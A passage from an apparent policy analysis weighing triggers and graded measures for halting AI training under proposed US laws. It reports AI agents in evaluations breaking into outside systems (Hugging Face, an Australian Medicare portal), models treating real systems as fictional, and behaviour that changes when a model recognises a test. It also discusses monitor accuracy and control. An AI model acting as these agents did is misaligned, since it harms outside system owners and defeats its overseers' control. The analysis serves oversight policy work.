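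The Australian case came earlier but became public later. On June 18, an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicine got past blocks on a government statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It reached non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, but the information it accessed was aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was angrier about the delay. The government had not detected the breach and did not hear of it until September 10, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

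The fourth event is an assessment that did not directly affect anyone outside OpenAI. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. By September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company believed that it did. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face breach.

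### Which triggers would have fired

The table applies each trigger to the published facts. It takes its figures for harm from the Kill Switch Act and treats unauthorized access to an outsider's system as the listed incident.

| Trigger | Hugging Face | Anthropic's incidents | Medicare portal | Astra's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done | No | No | No | No |
| Listed incident | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
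| Capability at OpenAI's "Critical" level | No | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Loss of oversight | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prudence | Probably | Probably | Arguable | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Arguable | No | No | Arguable in August |
| Kill Switch Act | Doubtful | Doubtful | Arguable | No |

A harm trigger would not have halted anything. The capability and incident triggers would have applied to different events. A capability trigger would have halted Astra, which had not broken into any system, but missed the actual break-ins. OpenAI described Astra as the first model it had designated "Critical", so neither of the named models behind the Hugging Face breach had that rating. Anthropic's models needed only basic skills to get into the systems they reached.

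The loss-of-oversight trigger fits all three breaches, but mostly in hindsight. OpenAI discovered the Medicare access on August 11, 54 days after it happened, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. To stop a breach in time, the trigger has to depend on something an inspector can see beforehand. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet before its tests, and monitoring the logs live, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. An inspector at Tarn Valley could ask for the record of the internet check and stop the test if there was none.

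It is harder to say who was imprudent. Both companies removed safeguards to measure what their models could do, which is a legitimate reason. Failing to confirm that a test is sealed is much harder to defend. The Medicare agent had internet access for an ordinary research task, so whether OpenAI was careless in that case depends on what it knew about its agents by June.

The FRONTIER Act has no exclusion for testing, and the Hugging Face breach was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The Secretary of Commerce would still have needed evidence of a risk to more than 50 people or $1 billion of property. The argument for such a risk was strongest while the agents were still active, before the public knew about them. With Astra, OpenAI's doubts in August would have supported a finding of material risk, but the harm was hardly "impending" while the model stayed inside the company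 under tighter controls.

### When a test escapes

All three breaches began in evaluations, so the Kill Switch Act's exclusion for structured testing could matter more than the list of incidents. Broadband Breakfast noted this problem in the Hugging Face case. A government lawyer would answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that the environment was no longer controlled once the models had left it. OpenAI could then argue that its evaluations were "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

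The Medicare agent is a closer case. It was looking up public figures on the open internet rather than in a controlled environment, and the task was not an attempt to provoke bad behavior. But TechRadar describes the work as an internal capability evaluation, which might be enough to make it structured testing.

The word "goal" is also a problem because OpenAI or Anthropic could argue that a model pursuing an intended goal by forbidden means is not a loss-of-control scenario. OpenAI believes its models were intent on solving the test it had set them, and Anthropic found no evidence that its models were pursuing goals of their own. The bill lists changing safety restrictions without authorization as an example of a loss-of-control scenario, but a court might read even that example as requiring an unintended goal.

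The exclusion for structured testing also removes the duty to report. A company would otherwise have 15 days after learning of a covered incident to tell Homeland Security. For the Medicare breach, that period would have ended on August 26, 15 days before OpenAI told the Australian government. If the breach counted as structured testing, the bill would have required no report.

Testers try to make a model deceive its monitor or resist a shutdown so that they can discover such behavior in a laboratory. If every such finding could lead to the model being shut down, developers would have a reason to run gentler tests. This justifies excluding tests only while their effects stay inside the test. Congress could end the exclusion as soon as a model reaches any system that the tester has no permission to use, and list that access as an incident whatever the model's goal. It would have to do this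 in the bill itself, because the yearly rulemaking determines which companies and technologies the law covers, not which incidents.

### How likely a disaster has to be

Neither bill gives an official a way to weigh a small chance of disaster against the certain cost of stopping. A simple rule would allow a halt if:

*probability of the harm × size of the loss × share the halt would avert > cost of the halt*

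The following inputs are illustrative. The harm would cost $1 billion, the FRONTIER Act's figure for property damage. A halt would avert 90 percent of the harm and would cost the developer, the operator and their customers $10 million a day, about twice the North cluster's rent.

A one-day halt costs $10 million, so it is then worthwhile if the probability of the $900 million harm exceeds about 1.1 percent. A 45-day halt, the longest provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, costs $450 million, so the probability must exceed 50 percent. A 90-day halt would only break even if the harm were certain. These probabilities are for the whole period, not for each day.

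The probability needed to justify a halt falls quickly as the potential loss grows. For a $100 billion loss, a 45-day halt needs a probability of only 0.5 percent. The required probability also depends on the share of the loss that the halt would avert, which is easy to overestimate. If the developer restarts the same run with the same flaw, the halt may only have postponed the harm. If a halt would avert 10 percent of the loss, even a single day needs a 10 percent chance of the $1 billion loss. The rule also leaves out deaths unless somebody puts a dollar value on them. At an assumed $12 million per life, fifty deaths would count as $600 million.

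Nobody knows the probability of a disaster, but the rule can also be applied in reverse. An official who wants a 45-day halt would have to state in writing either that a $1 billion disaster is as likely as not or why the loss could be much larger. A judge can question that statement more easily than a bare finding that the risk is "material".

The rule is easier to abuse when the imagined loss is very large. If an official imagines a loss of $10 trillion, a one-in-20,000 chance of it justifies a 45-day halt, and almost any frontier training run might qualify. The law should therefore also require evidence of a specific way this model could cause the harm.

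### Ten false alarms for every real one

Suppose an agency has a monitoring system that looks for a model preparing a serious attack. It detects 99 percent of real cases (its sensitivity) and wrongly raises an alarm in 1 percent of harmless ones. A real case occurs in one of every 1,000 facility-months, where a facility-month is one site operating for one month. These figures are also illustrative, and a real system would probably be less accurate.

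In 100,000 facility-months there would be 100 real cases, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise 999 false alarms in the other 99,900 months, so only about 9 percent of the 1,098 alarms would be real. With fifty licensed sites, the agency would receive about six false alarms a year and a real one roughly every twenty months.

An official should still take the alarm seriously, because it has raised the probability from 0.1 percent to 9 percent. Under the cost rule, a 9 percent chance of losing $1 billion justifies a halt of about eight days. If a second system with the same accuracy also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent, the probability rises to about 91 percent, which would justify a halt of about 81 days. These figures assume that every real case ends in the $1 billion loss. If only one in ten did, the first alarm would not justify a halt of even one full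 day.

The second check is useful mainly because it is independent of the first. Two systems that read the same incomplete logs will tend to make the same mistake, so the second alarm will add very little to the first.

Anthropic's review provides a measured rate for test runs, though not for facilities. It found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A monitor with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would have flagged about 1,410 harmless runs along with those six. That could help people choose which records to read first, but it would be a poor basis for an automatic shutdown. The true rate may be higher, because Anthropic could count only the incidents its review caught.

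### Who can supply the evidence

The developer usually has the most evidence of danger and the most to lose from acting on it. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the behavior behind the Hugging Face breach emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, more than two months before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Both accounts draw on a technical report by OpenAI, which deserves some credit for publishing it. But an agency that relied on OpenAI to recognize the danger would have missed it too.

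Victims are an even less reliable source. Hugging Face noticed the intruders, but the Australian government and the two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the time of its disclosure did not. Four victims is a tiny sample, but if a halt required a victim's complaint, it would often be delayed for a long time.

Outside researchers can help if they choose their own questions. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face breach. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Studying that week helps explain the attack, but determining when somebody could first have known that a halt was necessary would require the records from May and June. An agency that commissions such a study should let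 the investigators examine events as far back as the evidence leads them.

The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license independent organizations to assess the largest developers, with rules on conflicts of interest. An assessor would lose its license if its methods became obsolete. But nobody could sue it over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. This protection might persuade more organizations to become assessors, but it would also remove one reason for them to assess models carefully.

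The bill requires a technical assessment before the formal finding only if the Secretary has published methods for assessing the risk, which the assessment must then use. An official who wanted more discretion would therefore have a reason not to publish any methods. Congress could fix this by setting a deadline for publication.

### How far to trust an evaluation

A test is usually better evidence when it shows a dangerous ability than when it doesn't. A model that breaks into a well-protected practice system has shown that it can, but if it fails, the testers may have prompted it badly or given it too little time.

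High test scores can also mislead. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of hacking skill, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material before. It built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws and asked experts to try the model on well-protected software. These three kinds of evidence agree, which makes the "Critical" rating fairly credible, even though OpenAI did the work itself and the new test was small. A company also has less reason to exaggerate a finding that delays its own product.

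OpenAI's evidence that Astra behaves well should be treated with more caution. In simulated tests based on the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack forbidden targets 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. But if OpenAI had run 100 such tests, a model that attacked forbidden targets 3 percent of the time would still have passed all of them about one time in twenty. Over as many runs as Anthropic's 141,006, a 3 percent rate would mean more than 4,000 attacks.

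Simulated tests may also mislead, because a model's conduct can depend on whether it classifies its surroundings as a test. Anthropic's models entered real systems partly because they treated those systems as fictional, and a model that behaves well in a recognizable simulation might behave differently elsewhere. Anthropic found that its newest model had behaved best, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. Under a halt law, a failed test can therefore be enough to start a halt, but a single passed test should not be enough to end one.

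### Thresholds that go stale

The amount of computing used to train a model is easy to check, but it measures the effort that went into the model and only indirectly indicates how dangerous the model is. Suppose engineers halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. A model that needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would need 5 × 10²⁵ in 2028. The 2028 model would be just as dangerous, but it would fall below the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶.

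The bill would make this worse, because the Commerce Department could raise the threshold but never lower it. Officials would have to review the threshold at least every two years and consider efficiency gains each time, yet those gains are the main argument for lowering it.

The Kill Switch Act's threshold of $100 million in computing depends on prices instead. At Tarn Valley's price of two dollars per chip-hour, with chips running at a third of their maximum speed, $100 million buys about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the price fell to one dollar, it would buy twice as many, so larger models would fall outside the law. Homeland Security could correct this in its yearly update. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act sets a lower initial threshold of 10²⁵ operations and would also have officials adjust it every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence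 ban*.

Compute is still a reasonable basis for deciding which developers must keep logs and run tests, because a mistake there mostly results in extra paperwork. It should not be the basis for stopping a run, because the model on the North cluster need not change in any way when its training passes 10²⁶ operations.

### Matching the measure to the evidence

The scheme below allows mild measures on weak evidence and requires stronger evidence for harsher ones. A single trigger for every kind of halt would force Congress to set it either so high that halts come too late or so low that they stop too much. The scheme keeps the earlier proposal that an official can act alone for 72 hours, after which a judge must approve any extension, for up to thirty days.

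| Evidence | Strongest measure allowed | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| One credible but unconfirmed alarm about mass harm | Preserve the logs and pause the suspect job for 24 hours | Lapses unless an independent check supports it |
| A required log, test or isolation check is missing | Pause the work that depends on it | Developer supplies what is missing |
| A model has entered an outsider's system, or its developer cannot rule out a critical ability | Cut outside links and stop the risky type of work | Developer shows that the new safeguards work; a judge must approve more than 72 hours |
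| Sworn evidence of a specific route to mass harm, with independent support | Suspend the model's training and use | A judge must approve more than 72 hours |
| An attack is under way, or the developer cannot or will not stop the model | Operator disconnects the cluster at once | Inspectors confirm that the danger is over; a judge must approve more than 72 hours |

Closing the whole of Tarn Valley would be possible only in the last case, and only if the operator could not isolate the cluster. Carelessness alone would not justify any of these measures, but it could support an ordinary order, which gives the developer a hearing first.

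Under this scheme, the warning signs at OpenAI in the spring could have led to a one-day pause and an outside check if OpenAI had reported them. The breach in July would have justified disconnecting the agents immediately. An official could also have stopped Anthropic's hacking tests until someone confirmed that they had no internet connection. Anthropic stopped them itself on July 23, the day it found the first suspicious records, so an order would have added little except a check on the restart.

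A September order about the Medicare portal would have come nearly three months too late to help the portal, but it could still have stopped OpenAI from sending similar agents onto the internet unattended until the company had shown that they respected a refusal. Astra would have met the third standard on August 7, when OpenAI could not rule out a critical ability. OpenAI would then have had to strengthen its safeguards before continuing the riskier training, which is close to what it chose to do.

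The hardest case for the scheme is a single unconfirmed alarm about an enormous loss. The cost rule might support stopping for months, but the table allows only a day. The short limit is defensible if a second check can be finished in that time, since the official will then know much more and little will have been lost. If checking a frontier model will take longer, as it sometimes will, the official should ask a judge for the number of days the check needs and explain what it will measure.
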